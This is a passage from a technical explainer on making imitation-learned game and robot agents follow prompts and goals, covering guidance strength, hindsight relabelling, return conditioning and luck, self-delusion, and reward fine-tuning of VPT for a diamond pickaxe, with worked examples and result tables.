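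$$\text{score}(a) = (1+\lambda)\, f(a \mid h, z) - \lambda\, f(a \mid h)$$

Here *f* is the network's logit for an action, which is the logarithm of its probability up to a constant. The number λ is the strength of the guidance. Turning the scores back into probabilities gives

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a \mid h, z)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid h, z)}{\pi(a \mid h)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

If the prompt makes an action twice as likely, guidance of strength 1 doubles the action's weight again, and strength 3 multiplies it by eight. Guidance reduces the weights of actions that the prompt makes less likely in the same way.

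In the pickaxe example, treat the choice of tool as a single action. Habit gives the wooden pickaxe 10% and the prompt raises this to 20%. In odds, that is a change from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Each unit of guidance multiplies the odds by 2.25 once more:

| Guidance strength λ | Odds, wooden to stone | Probability of the wooden pickaxe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prompt alone) | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 36% |
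| 3 | 2.85 | 74% |
| 5 | 14.4 | 94% |

Raising the guidance strength from 0 to 5 gives the evidence from the prompt six times as much weight, without adding to what the agent has learned about pickaxes. This compensates for the policy having learned to give that evidence too little weight.

In STEVE-1, guidance increased the wood collected by a factor of 15 and the dirt by a factor of 7.5, compared with the same agent at guidance strength 0. The large effect on wood makes sense because taking a log requires about 60 attack actions in a row, so a small change in the probability of each action can greatly change how often the agent finishes. Suppose the unprompted policy continues an attack with probability 0.90 at each step and the prompted policy with probability 0.95. The prompted policy would finish a log in only 5% of attempts. Guidance of strength 3 would raise the probability per step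 to 0.994, and the agent would finish in 72% of attempts.

Performance in these tests peaked at a strength of about 5 to 7 and then declined. The formula suggests a reason. Guidance rewards a high ratio between the two predictions, even if both predictions are tiny and the ratio is mostly error. Imagine an agent beside a tree with three options. Without a prompt, it hits the tree with probability 30%, drops the item in its hand with probability 0.01%, and otherwise walks on. A prompt for wood raises the first figure to 60% and, through a small error in the network, the second to 0.05%. The error is harmless until guidance amplifies it:

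| Guidance strength λ | Hits the tree | Walks on | Drops the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 7 | 66% | under 0.1% | 34% |
| 10 | 11% | under 0.1% | 89% |

The useful action's probability has doubled while the useless one's has increased fivefold, so strong enough guidance will always favour the useless one. The network has also seen the fewest examples of rare actions, and its ratios for them are the least reliable. Strong guidance can also take the agent into situations that players seldom reached, where all its predictions are worse.

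### What the prompts changed

With a text instruction and guidance, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as an unprompted VPT agent, and it travelled 4.3 times as far when told to explore. The dirt ratio is so high partly because the unprompted agent collects very little dirt. Although its episodes were half as long, STEVE-1 also gathered 3.3 times as much dirt, 8.1 times as many seeds and 4.4 times as much wood as the VPT agent steered by captions. Lifshitz and colleagues ran only ten episodes per prompt, compared with Baker and colleagues' 1,000, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

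When prompted to do something unrelated to wood, such as breaking a flower, STEVE-1 collected less wood than the unprompted agent did. This is a better sign of steerability because the prompt was reducing habitual behaviour as well as adding the requested behaviour.

Most of the agent's skill came from VPT. The extra training that made it respond to instructions used about 1% as much computing as VPT's own training, because the agent could already do most of the tasks it was instructed to do. When Lifshitz and colleagues trained the same network on the same recordings without starting from VPT's weights, it could collect dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees.

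Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 robustly completed 12 of the 13 tasks in their own early-game test set. Eleven of the 13 are short activities, such as looking at the sky, breaking leaves and going underwater. The other two, building a tower and making planks, require several steps. The researchers checked recordings of the short tasks by hand and found that the agent still confused some related goals, such as swimming and going underwater.

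The exact words of the prompt also mattered a great deal. These are the average amounts of dirt that the agent collected with different prompts:

| Prompt | Dirt collected |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 |
| "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" | 26.7 |

The agent collected nearly 27 blocks of dirt when prompted with a string of near-synonyms, but about a third as many when told to "get dirt." Testing only the plain request would have underestimated its ability. Similar strings increased the wood it collected by a factor of 1.6 and the seeds by a factor of 3.3. Video prompts often worked better than text, either because the text-to-goal network loses some of the meaning or because a clip shows the task more precisely.

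*MineDreamer* (2024), which presents a competing agent, is harsher and says STEVE-1 struggles with natural-language prompts even after extensive prompt engineering. MineDreamer's agent generates a series of pictures of the next stage of the task and uses them as visual prompts, which give the low-level policy a more precise goal at each step.

An agent can respond strongly to a prompt but follow the wrong part of it. When Lifshitz and colleagues prompted STEVE-1 with a clip of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal of any kind and punched that. They relate this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Guidance would not solve the problem, because it would strengthen whatever goal the policy had taken from the clip.

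### Tasks that need several prompts

STEVE-1 almost never built a tower when its only prompt was a clip of tower-building, because it first needed blocks. Lifshitz and colleagues then gave it two clips in sequence, prompting the agent to collect dirt for the first 1,500 steps (75 seconds) and to build a tower for the next 1,500. With this prompt chaining, it built a tower in 50% of attempts. Prompting it first for logs and then for planks raised its success rate at making wooden planks from close to zero to 70%.

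Much of the difference comes from the training data. Every relabelled goal was at most ten seconds away, so the policy was never trained on a goal that takes two minutes. Lifshitz and colleagues tried limits of up to 20 seconds, but performance fell as the limit rose beyond ten. When a goal is further away, the actions just after it is set have less to do with reaching it, so the label is less informative.

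Chaining leaves the planning to whoever writes the prompts. The writer has to know that a tower needs dirt, and the prompt changes after a fixed time even if the agent has not collected enough. Some agents use a language model to write the prompts instead. This can help with long tasks, but every step still depends on the policy following its prompt.

### Breaking habits during training

More recent game agents, such as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of text and images. Such a model handles language far better than VPT did with the small text input that Baker and colleagues added, but training on human play can still teach it habits that override its instructions.

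*Game-TARS* (2025) reports this problem in an agent that ByteDance's Seed team trained on more than 20,000 hours of game recordings together with text and image data. After the main training, the model sometimes pressed the space bar to jump even when its instructions said to use the up arrow. It also tended to press common keys, such as W, which moves a character forward in many games, regardless of what was on the screen. The team calls this second problem "behavioral inertia".

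Its remedy was to change the controls at random during further training. In one example, every press of W in a recording becomes a press of X, and the instructions state that X means "move forward". Other examples use different bindings. A policy that presses W out of habit is now usually wrong, so it has to use the instructions to predict the right key. In the formula, the text is now strong evidence about the action, so the policy learns to give it a large weight.

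This corrects the agent's habits in using keys more directly than its habits in choosing goals. An agent could learn to read every new set of controls and still use them to make a stone pickaxe when asked for a wooden one. To teach it to follow the request, the training data would need recordings in which players in similar situations pursued different goals and the instruction indicated which goal. The team also added a task instruction to every recording in this stage of training, which should help if the instructions are accurate and varied enough.

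A related problem is that players hold keys down. In the Game-TARS data, more than 90% of actions were the same as the one before, so a policy could achieve a low loss by repeating itself. The team reduced the weight of repeated actions in the loss. The first step of a new action counts fully, the next identical step counts half, the one after that a quarter, and so on:

$$L = -\sum_t \gamma^{\,k_t-1} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t), \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

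The history *H*_t contains the earlier observations and actions, and *k*_t is the number of steps the current action has lasted. With this change, the model's overall accuracy in predicting human actions fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on actions that differed from the previous one rose from 12% to 39%. Its success rate in combat tasks also rose, from 15% to 22%. As with the VPT models of different sizes, the model that predicted human play less accurately performed better as an agent.

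The team compared a version of Game-TARS with other agents on a set of more than 800 Minecraft tasks:

| Agent | Exploring and handling objects | Crafting in menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| STEVE-1 | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, based on a vision-language model | 42% | 37% | 31% |
| Game-TARS | 72% | 55% | 66% |

STEVE-1 scores much lower on the new tasks than its earlier 12 successes out of 13, but these tasks are far more varied and many probably exceed its skills. It does little better than VPT, which cannot take instructions at all. The table does not separate how well an agent follows instructions from how skilled it is at the tasks. Game-TARS has a larger network and much more varied training data, so it may be better at both. Data from other games raised Game-TARS's Minecraft success rate from 42% to 65%, and further data from outside games raised it to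 72%. The published comparisons vary the data, the amount of reasoning and the loss, so they do not isolate the effect of changing the controls.

### Measuring steerability in humanoid robots

Gao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models*, try to measure steerability separately from the ability to generate behaviour. They tested nine models that generate whole-body movements for a humanoid robot from inputs such as text, speech or video. Steerability concerns whether a robot that can move properly also does what the user asked. If the robot falls over when told to raise its right leg, they count this as a failure to generate a behaviour rather than a failure of steerability.

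The RoboSteer benchmark has three levels. At level 1, the model must produce a movement from one description or example, or complete a movement from part of it. Level 2 adds a constraint, such as a speed, a direction, a number of repetitions or a body part the robot must not use. At level 3, the model must follow several instructions in sequence, for example by imitating a video and then carrying out a written request.

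A generation score combines how closely the movements resemble the target movements with how well they match the input. The steering score then multiplies this by the degree to which the robot fulfilled the request at each level, a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{BS}_l = \text{BG} \times \prod_{k=1}^{l} \text{IR}_k$$

BG is the generation score, IR_k is the degree of fulfilment at level *k*, and BS_l is the steering score at level *l*. The six models that take text scored as follows:

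| Model | Generation | Steering, level 1 | Steering, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCraft | 114.9 | 64.0 | 22.7 |
| GEM | 114.1 | 68.4 | 16.1 |
| LoM | 104.6 | 66.3 | 16.8 |
| UniAct | 102.4 | 58.0 | 12.8 |
| UH-1 | 96.6 | 49.0 | 18.5 |
| TextOp | 82.7 | 43.5 | 20.4 |

Gao and colleagues argue that steerability is a distinct capability partly because the steering scores are lower than the generation scores. That comparison proves little, since multiplying a score by numbers below 1 can only reduce it. The changes in ranking are better evidence, as TextOp has the lowest generation score but the second-highest once constraints apply. It keeps 47% of its level 1 score at level 2, while GEM keeps 24%.

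Every text model scores higher at level 3 than at level 2, and GEM rises from 16.1 to 42.1. This is impossible under the printed formula, because level 3 multiplies the score by another factor of at most 1. The level 3 scores must have been calculated differently, so they cannot show whether combined instructions are harder than constraints.

Restrictions on a body part were the hardest of the level 2 constraints. Gao and colleagues suggest that the models learn whole-body patterns of movement without learning to control individual parts, and the robot also has to keep its balance. Models also seldom learn prohibitions, such as not using one arm, from recordings of ordinary movement.

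### Removing an unwanted behaviour from the weights

A prohibition that always applies doesn't have to be in the prompt. In *Behavior Uncloning*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that learned to hand someone a knife from demonstrations. Some demonstrators offered the handle and others the blade, so the cloned policy does both. Wang and colleagues edit the policy's weights so that it favors offering the handle without an instruction each time.

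Their method, MoRE (for "mode redirection"), starts with recordings that people have labelled by the way the robot did the task, such as handle-first or blade-first. These can be the original demonstrations or new attempts by the policy itself. A classifier learns to predict the label from the policy's internal features or its proposed actions. The researchers then freeze the classifier and adjust the policy to minimise

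$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + \gamma L_{\text{redirect}}, \qquad L_{\text{redirect}} = -\log \sum_{m \in S} q(m \mid r_\theta)$$

The set *S* contains the acceptable ways of doing the task, and q(m | r_θ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to way *m*, based on the policy's features *r*_θ. The redirect term pushes the policy towards behaviour that the classifier classifies as acceptable. The retain term is the ordinary cloning loss on acceptable examples, which preserves the skill.

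Wang and colleagues apply the redirect term only where the classifier gives the unwanted behaviour a probability below one half. Early in a handover, the robot can still turn the knife either way. Once it has committed to offering the blade, pushing its actions towards the other behaviour is more likely to spoil the movement than to change the choice. Training takes fewer than 500 updates. They then discard the classifier, and the edited policy runs as fast as the original.

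An attempt counts as a success only if the robot completes the task in an acceptable way. On four simulated tasks, the edit raised the average success rate by 44 percentage points. In one, where the robot pushes an object past a wall on a chosen side, success rose from 37% to 81%. A competing method that steers the policy at run time reached 70% on this task and made the policy more than eight times slower.

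Both terms of the loss, retain and redirect, were necessary. In a navigation task for a four-legged robot, the original policy always reached its destination but took the requested route only half the time. Training with the retain term alone barely changed either result. With the redirect term alone, the robot reached its destination in only 53% of attempts. With the full method, it reached the destination by the requested route in 84% of attempts but failed to arrive in nearly all the others, so the edit made it somewhat less reliable at navigation than the original policy.

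Unlike a prompt, the edit applies to every later run, so a user who wants a different behaviour needs another edit. Someone must also identify the unwanted behaviour and label examples of it beforehand. Wang and colleagues caution that the method is not "a certified safety layer". They tested it on a robot model based on a vision-language model, in a task with four possible routes. The edited policy completed the task in 87% of attempts but took the requested route in only 59%. Nearly a third of its completed runs still used a route that the edit was supposed to remove.

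## Why asking for an outcome differs from choosing the best action

A policy trained with hindsight relabelling predicts what players did in recordings where a given outcome followed. A user who prompts it with that outcome usually wants the action most likely to bring it about. An optimiser looks for that action by comparing the results of different actions. The policy and an optimiser often choose the same action, but they can differ when players seldom took the best one or when their success depended on luck.

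Bayes' rule gives the difference exactly. Let *h* be the history, *a* an action and *g* the event that the player reaches the goal. A policy that has matched its data perfectly follows

$$\pi(a \mid h, g) = \pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{P(g \mid h, a)}{P(g \mid h)}$$

The term π(a | h) is how often players take the action regardless of the goal, and P(g | h, a) is how often players who take it go on to reach the goal. The denominator is the same for every action and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prompted policy therefore multiplies how common an action is by its chance of success, while an optimiser uses only the chance of success.

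### Two routes to one village

Suppose players can try to reach a village by two routes. Only 10% of players take route A, which succeeds 90% of the time. The other 90% take route B, perhaps because its entrance is easier to see, but it succeeds only 20% of the time. An unprompted agent copies these habits and succeeds in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27% of attempts.

Of every 100 players, 9 reach the village by route A and 18 by route B. An agent prompted to reach the village therefore takes route A a third of the time, and succeeds in 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 43% of attempts. An agent that always took route A would succeed in 90%. More recordings would not raise the prompted agent's success rate, because it already chooses each route as often as the successful players did.

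Guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt at run time, does close it. Putting Bayes' rule into the guidance formula gives

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid h, g) \propto \pi(a \mid h)\,P(g \mid h, a)^{1+\lambda}$$

| Agent | Takes route A | Reaches the village |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 10% | 27% |
| Prompted, no guidance | 33% | 43% |
| Guidance strength 1 | 69% | 68% |
| Guidance strength 3 | 98% | 88% |
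| Guidance strength 5 | 99.9% | 90% |

At strength 5, the agent takes route A almost every time, even though nine in ten players took route B.

### How much the prompt alone can improve

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calculates the gain from imitating successful attempts. For a single choice, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average, with each action weighted by how often players take it. In the village example, the success rates have an average of 27% and a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The relative improvement is therefore (21/27)², or about 60%, which raises the average success rate from 27% to 43%.

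If the actions have similar success rates, the prompt has almost no effect. In Russo's example, players choose equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. But Russo proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate below that of the policy that produced the recordings.

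That comparison matters when one collection of recordings serves many goals. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that relabelling experience with its outcomes and then imitating it does not necessarily improve a policy, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. It can also make the policy worse, as in the village example. Suppose an agent already takes route A in 95% of episodes when asked for the village, but always takes route B when asked for something else. If its recordings contain equal numbers of both requests, it took route A in 47.5% of the recorded episodes. Relabelling every arrival at the village as a success and imitating those episodes would lower the probability of taking route A when asked for the village from 95% to 80%.

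A different problem arises when success depends on several actions in a row. Suppose players can cross a narrow bridge over lava or take a detour that works half the time. Only 5% of players who step onto the bridge walk slowly, and 99% of those get across. The rest run, and 2% of those get across, so about 7% of players on the bridge succeed. If players choose the two routes equally often, the prompted agent steps onto the bridge only 12% of the time, and guidance makes it avoid the bridge almost completely. Yet the best plan is to take the bridge and walk slowly. The agent avoids the bridge because most of the recorded players who stepped onto it failed, even though a skilled agent would succeed. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls this predictor-policy incoherence.

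Repeated training can correct this. After one round of imitating successes, the agent walks slowly on the bridge 72% of the time. This makes the bridge the better choice, and later rounds make the agent take it more often. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that such rounds approach the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy already takes. Their analysis assumes exact success rates, which a real agent would have to estimate from a limited number of attempts. In the village example, five rounds bring the success rate within one percentage point of 90%. With Russo's two nearly equal options, the agent would need about 230 rounds to choose the better one 99% of the time.

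### Asking for a score

A goal can also be a number. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on recordings in which each step is labelled with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. This is hindsight relabelling with a score as the goal. At run time, the user enters a desired total, and the program subtracts each reward as the agent receives it. If the user asks for 10 and the agent receives 3, the next request is for 7.

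In one test, the agent had to pick up a key in the first room, pass through an empty room and reach a door in the third. The training recordings came from an agent that moved at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time. With 10,000 of these recordings, ordinary cloning had a success rate of 1.6%, and the network prompted for success had a rate of 94.6%.

Cloning only the successful recordings worked just as well, at 95.1%. On simulated movement tasks, cloning the best 10% of the data also matched Decision Transformer on average. Decision Transformer usually did better on Atari games, where Chen and colleagues used much smaller datasets. They suggest that it learned useful things from low-scoring recordings, which are discarded when only the best data is cloned.

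The improvement from 3% to 95% is far greater than in the village example. If the same actions always have the same results, a perfect imitator of successful attempts will always succeed, because it repeats sequences of actions that worked. A key-and-door puzzle on a grid comes close to this. In the village calculation, each route fails by chance, for example because a monster appears, and an agent cannot repeat another player's good luck.

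### When a high score was luck

Suppose an agent can choose a safe option that always scores 5, or a gamble that scores 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. Every recording with a score of 10 contains the gamble. An agent asked for 10 will therefore always gamble and score 1 on average, which is worse than if it had been asked for 5 and chosen the safe option.

This is consistent with Russo's guarantee. The prompt has increased the chance of scoring exactly 10, as requested, but the user wanted a high average. Guidance would not help, because the gamble is the only action that can produce the requested score.

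*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example where even a modest request goes wrong. One of three actions always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. The recorded players chose equally among the three. An agent asked for 1 takes the losing gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. Guidance would help here because the safe action is twice as likely as the gamble to produce a 1. At strength 5, the agent would take the safe action 98% of the time and average about 0.95.

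Paster and colleagues tested this and two more complicated games. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four, and the opponent had a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column. Part of the training data came from a policy that always played in that column, so some of its wins came from the opponent's lapses. In 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the agent had to create a tile worth 128. They compared Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the average result of each action, and with ESPER, their own method. The table shows the best average score each method reached, where the maximum is 1:

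| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain, because Paster and colleagues also write that an agent conditioned on scores averaged no more than 0.2 in that game. In the game 2048, Decision Transformer did not improve when its data was increased twentyfold, to five million frames.

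### When asking for a score works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that an agent earns close to the score requested under three conditions:

- The requested score is common enough, occurring in at least a share α of recordings from every starting point.
- The environment is nearly predictable, so that an action has an unexpected result with probability at most ε.
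- The request falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer.

For an episode of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is then at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

If nothing unexpected ever happens, ε is 0 and the agent earns what the user asked for. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and ten steps, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. With 100 steps the bound is 120 points, more than the maximum score, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

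The user also has to know what to ask for. Asking for 5 would solve the problem in the example with the safe 5, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that sometimes no request does. Suppose the only possible scores are 0 for failure and 1 for success. 10% of the time, players take an action with a 90% chance of success, and the rest of the time they take one with a 10% chance. An agent asked for 1 chooses each action half the time, and the user can't request a higher score.

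Even in a perfectly predictable game, good scores may be too rare in the recordings for asking for one to work. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game with two branches, where the right action earns 1 point per step in the better branch and 0.5 in the worse. Players take that action 10% of the time in the better branch and 50% in the worse. A total of 5 is therefore about 98 times as likely from the worse branch, so asking for 5 sends the agent there. Only asking for more than *H*/2, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, would send it to the better branch, because the worse branch cannot score that high. Seeing such a score even once would take about 10^(*H*/2) recordings, or ten billion for an episode of 20 steps.

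### Removing luck from the request

Paster and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent can reliably reach a requested outcome only if the outcome contains no information about chance events. A score of 10 in the gamble doesn't meet this condition because it reveals that the gamble paid off, whereas the player's choice of action meets it because it reveals nothing about the payout.

ESPER turns this into a training method. One network sorts recordings into groups, and a second predicts what the environment will do next, using the group as an input. The first network learns to form groups that help predict the player's actions but not the environment's response. ESPER then labels each recording with its group's average score. In the example above, every gamble, including the lucky ones, would be labeled 1, so a user who asked for 5 would get the safe option.

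ESPER depends on a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings. Paster and colleagues did not test it on visual goals. Lifshitz and colleagues, who included all three of ESPER's designers, later used visual goals for STEVE-1 without this correction. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) takes an approach similar to ESPER's, conditioning only on what the agent can control, and reports better results than ordinary score conditioning in highly random environments.

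Another way to remove luck is to condition on an action's advantage, the difference between its average result and the policy's usual result. If players choose equally between the safe 5 and the gamble worth 1, their average is 3, so the safe option has an advantage of 2 and the gamble −2. The gamble's occasional payout of 10 does not change this. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) combines this idea with guidance and proves that giving more weight to high-advantage actions improves the policy under certain conditions. The user can set the strength of the guidance at run time. This method requires estimating each action's average result, which Decision Transformer was designed to avoid.

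The network may also ignore the advantage, just as game agents ignore instructions. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) found that training updates from true advantages pointed in almost the same direction as those from random numbers. The resulting policies largely behaved as if they had no advantage input.

### When an agent's own action counts as evidence

Recorded players may succeed because they know something that the agent cannot observe. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator without this knowledge opens each box half the time, since the expert opened each equally often. Because the box that the expert opened contained the prize in every recording, the imitator predicts the prize with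 certainty once it has chosen a box, although the real chance is one half.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Write θ for the hidden fact and *o* for what the agent observes after its action. A model that treats the action as the expert's computes

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The middle factor is correct for an expert, whose choice depends on θ. But the agent chose without knowing θ, so its own action is no evidence about θ, and the calculation should leave that factor out. In causal inference, this means treating the action as an intervention, something the agent imposed on the situation.

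Ortega and colleagues show the effect in a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an agent imitating the expert plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if another machine is the best, so the agent should become less confident that machine 3 is the best. But the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. If the agent treats its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 6 × 1/3 = 2, and so becomes more confident after losing.

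In two of Ortega and colleagues' three printed runs, this imitator settled on a wrong machine. In one of those, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. When its actions were treated as interventions, the agent tried more machines at first and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs.

The same feedback was harmless in the earlier example of an agent beside a tree, where one hit made further hits more likely. The hidden fact there was the player's goal, which an agent can adopt by acting on it, but digging does not change where diamonds are. If some Minecraft players had seen where the diamonds were and dug straight towards them, a clone that started digging at random might continue in the same direction with the same confidence.

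Prompting for success does not solve the problem. Every recording of the two boxes ends with a prize, so an agent asked for the prize still picks each box half the time. Ortega and colleagues argue that conditioning on a goal can itself cause a delusion, because the agent then infers hidden facts from a success that has not happened.

Their remedy is counterfactual teaching. During training, the agent acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The loss penalises the agent for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the agent's own action stays in its history. In the slot machine game, the agent would learn that it can't tell from its own past choices which machine is best.

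This requires an expert who is available during training and knows the hidden fact. Recordings like those VPT used contain only what players did, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such recordings alone as an open problem. Even data covering every possible sequence of events would not help. But the delusion shrinks when observations reveal the hidden fact, for example when the diamonds are already visible.

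### Goals that no player reached

If no recorded player reached a goal, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the data do not determine the probability of each action. The network will still output probabilities, but they depend on how it generalises from other goals.

Asking for a higher score than any in the training data sometimes works. When Chen and colleagues did this with Decision Transformer in the Atari game Seaquest, it beat the best recording. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that existing methods respond very differently to such requests. Most recordings have low scores, so the networks train on few examples even near the top of the recorded range. The paper aims only to stop a request above the recorded maximum from making the agent perform worse, even if the agent cannot fulfil it.

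An agent can reach some other goals only by combining parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. Suppose some players walk from a village to a cave and ignore the diamonds there, while others start in the cave and mine them. No recording goes from the village to the diamonds. Dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each situation from the situations it can lead to, would show that the cave is worth reaching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that score conditioning cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data, because it labels each action with the result of the recording it came from. In their tests on simulated mazes that required stitching, methods based on dynamic programming did much better. *Dichotomy of Control* removes the effect of luck but does not solve this problem.

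An action that players never took is even harder to learn. In Brun and Sun's analysis, an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero after any number of rounds, however good it is. Real networks give every action at least a small probability, so an agent could discover a new method by accident and then learn to repeat it, but on a long task that accident may never happen.

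## What fine-tuning with a reward adds

Reward fine-tuning continues a cloned agent's training with reinforcement learning, so the agent learns from the results of its own actions as well as from recordings of human play. If it takes a gamble that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten, it also experiences the nine losses. Training then makes the gamble more or less likely depending on the average result. Fine-tuning also builds the objective into the agent's weights, so the agent doesn't need a prompt to specify it.

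### The diamond pickaxe experiment

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned VPT to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new Minecraft world. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. They have to collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better pickaxe and a furnace, smelt iron for a third pickaxe, and then find three diamonds deep underground.

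An agent rewarded only for the finished pickaxe would almost certainly never have earned that reward. Baker and colleagues therefore rewarded every item a player needs to make the pickaxe, along with coal and torches. A program can read the agent's inventory, so no person had to judge its play.

| Tier | Rewarded items | Total on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs at 1/8 each, 20 planks at 1/20, 16 sticks at 1/16, 11 cobblestones at 1/11; crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe and furnace at 1 each | 8 |
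| Coal | 5 pieces of coal at 2/5 each, 16 torches at 1/8 | 4 |
| Iron | 3 pieces of iron ore at 4/3 each, 3 iron ingots at 4/3, iron pickaxe at 4 | 12 |
| Diamond | Diamonds at 8/3 each and diamond pickaxes at 8 each, without limit | 16 for three diamonds and one pickaxe |

The rewards up to the first diamond pickaxe total 40. The agent gets only a small reward for each item that players gather in bulk, since otherwise it might make planks and neglect the crafting table.

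Even this reward can encourage the wrong behavior. The agent can collect cobblestone fastest by digging straight down as soon as it has a wooden pickaxe. But that leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs the table again to make a stone pickaxe.

In its simplest form, training with a reward minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

This is the cloning loss with two changes. The actions *a*_t are the agent's own, and each is weighted by *A*_t, an estimate of how much better its result is than the usual result from that situation. An extra output of the network, the value function, learns to predict that usual result. Baker and colleagues used a more elaborate version, phasic policy gradient, which also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

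Each action of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.999. A reward 1,000 actions (50 seconds) away keeps 37% of its value. Players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, and a reward that far away keeps less than 0.005% of its value. The diamond reward therefore gives the agent almost no incentive to chop its first tree, so that incentive has to come from the smaller rewards.

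Training took about six days on 80 graphics processors and nearly 57,000 ordinary processors, which mostly ran the game. The agent played about 1.4 million episodes of 12,000 actions each, or 233,000 hours, more than three times the length of the web video used to train the base agent. To save computation, Baker and colleagues used a version of VPT with 248 million parameters, about half the size of their largest model.

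### Four training runs and a human comparison

Baker and colleagues gave the same reward to agents with different starting points. In three of the runs, the agent began as a clone, and two of these also used a KL term, which penalised the agent for departing from the clone's behaviour.

| Starting point | KL term | Average reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost none | Some sticks from broken leaves, no reliable wood collection |
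| Base agent | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Base agent, cloned further on early-game video | Yes | 25 | Diamond pickaxe |
| Base agent, cloned further on early-game video | No | Stalled after 100,000 episodes | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

These averages fit the reward table. All the wood and stone items plus the iron ore are together worth 12, and everything up to the iron pickaxe is worth 24. An agent that gets only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables can earn at most 4.

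The best agent did better than people on two of the last three items:

| Item | Best agent | People with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% of episodes | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Players need an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. Both the agent and the people found a diamond in about a quarter of the episodes in which they had made an iron pickaxe, so the agent's advantage is that it makes the iron pickaxe more reliably. The people were much better at the next step, making a diamond pickaxe. About 80% of those who found a diamond did so, compared with roughly one in eight for the agent. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks, so an agent that finds its first diamond near the end of an episode may run out of time. The agent had also practiced this step far less than any other.

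OpenAI got the human figures by asking contractors to make a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes, so the contractors may have hurried less than an agent with only 10 minutes. Each of the four results comes from a single training run, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. The differences between the runs are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but figures such as the 2.5% could well change if the runs were repeated.

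### What cloning on narrower data contributed

Two of the four agents had an extra stage of behavioural cloning before they received any reward. Baker and colleagues tested what such a stage does by itself, using two sets of recordings.

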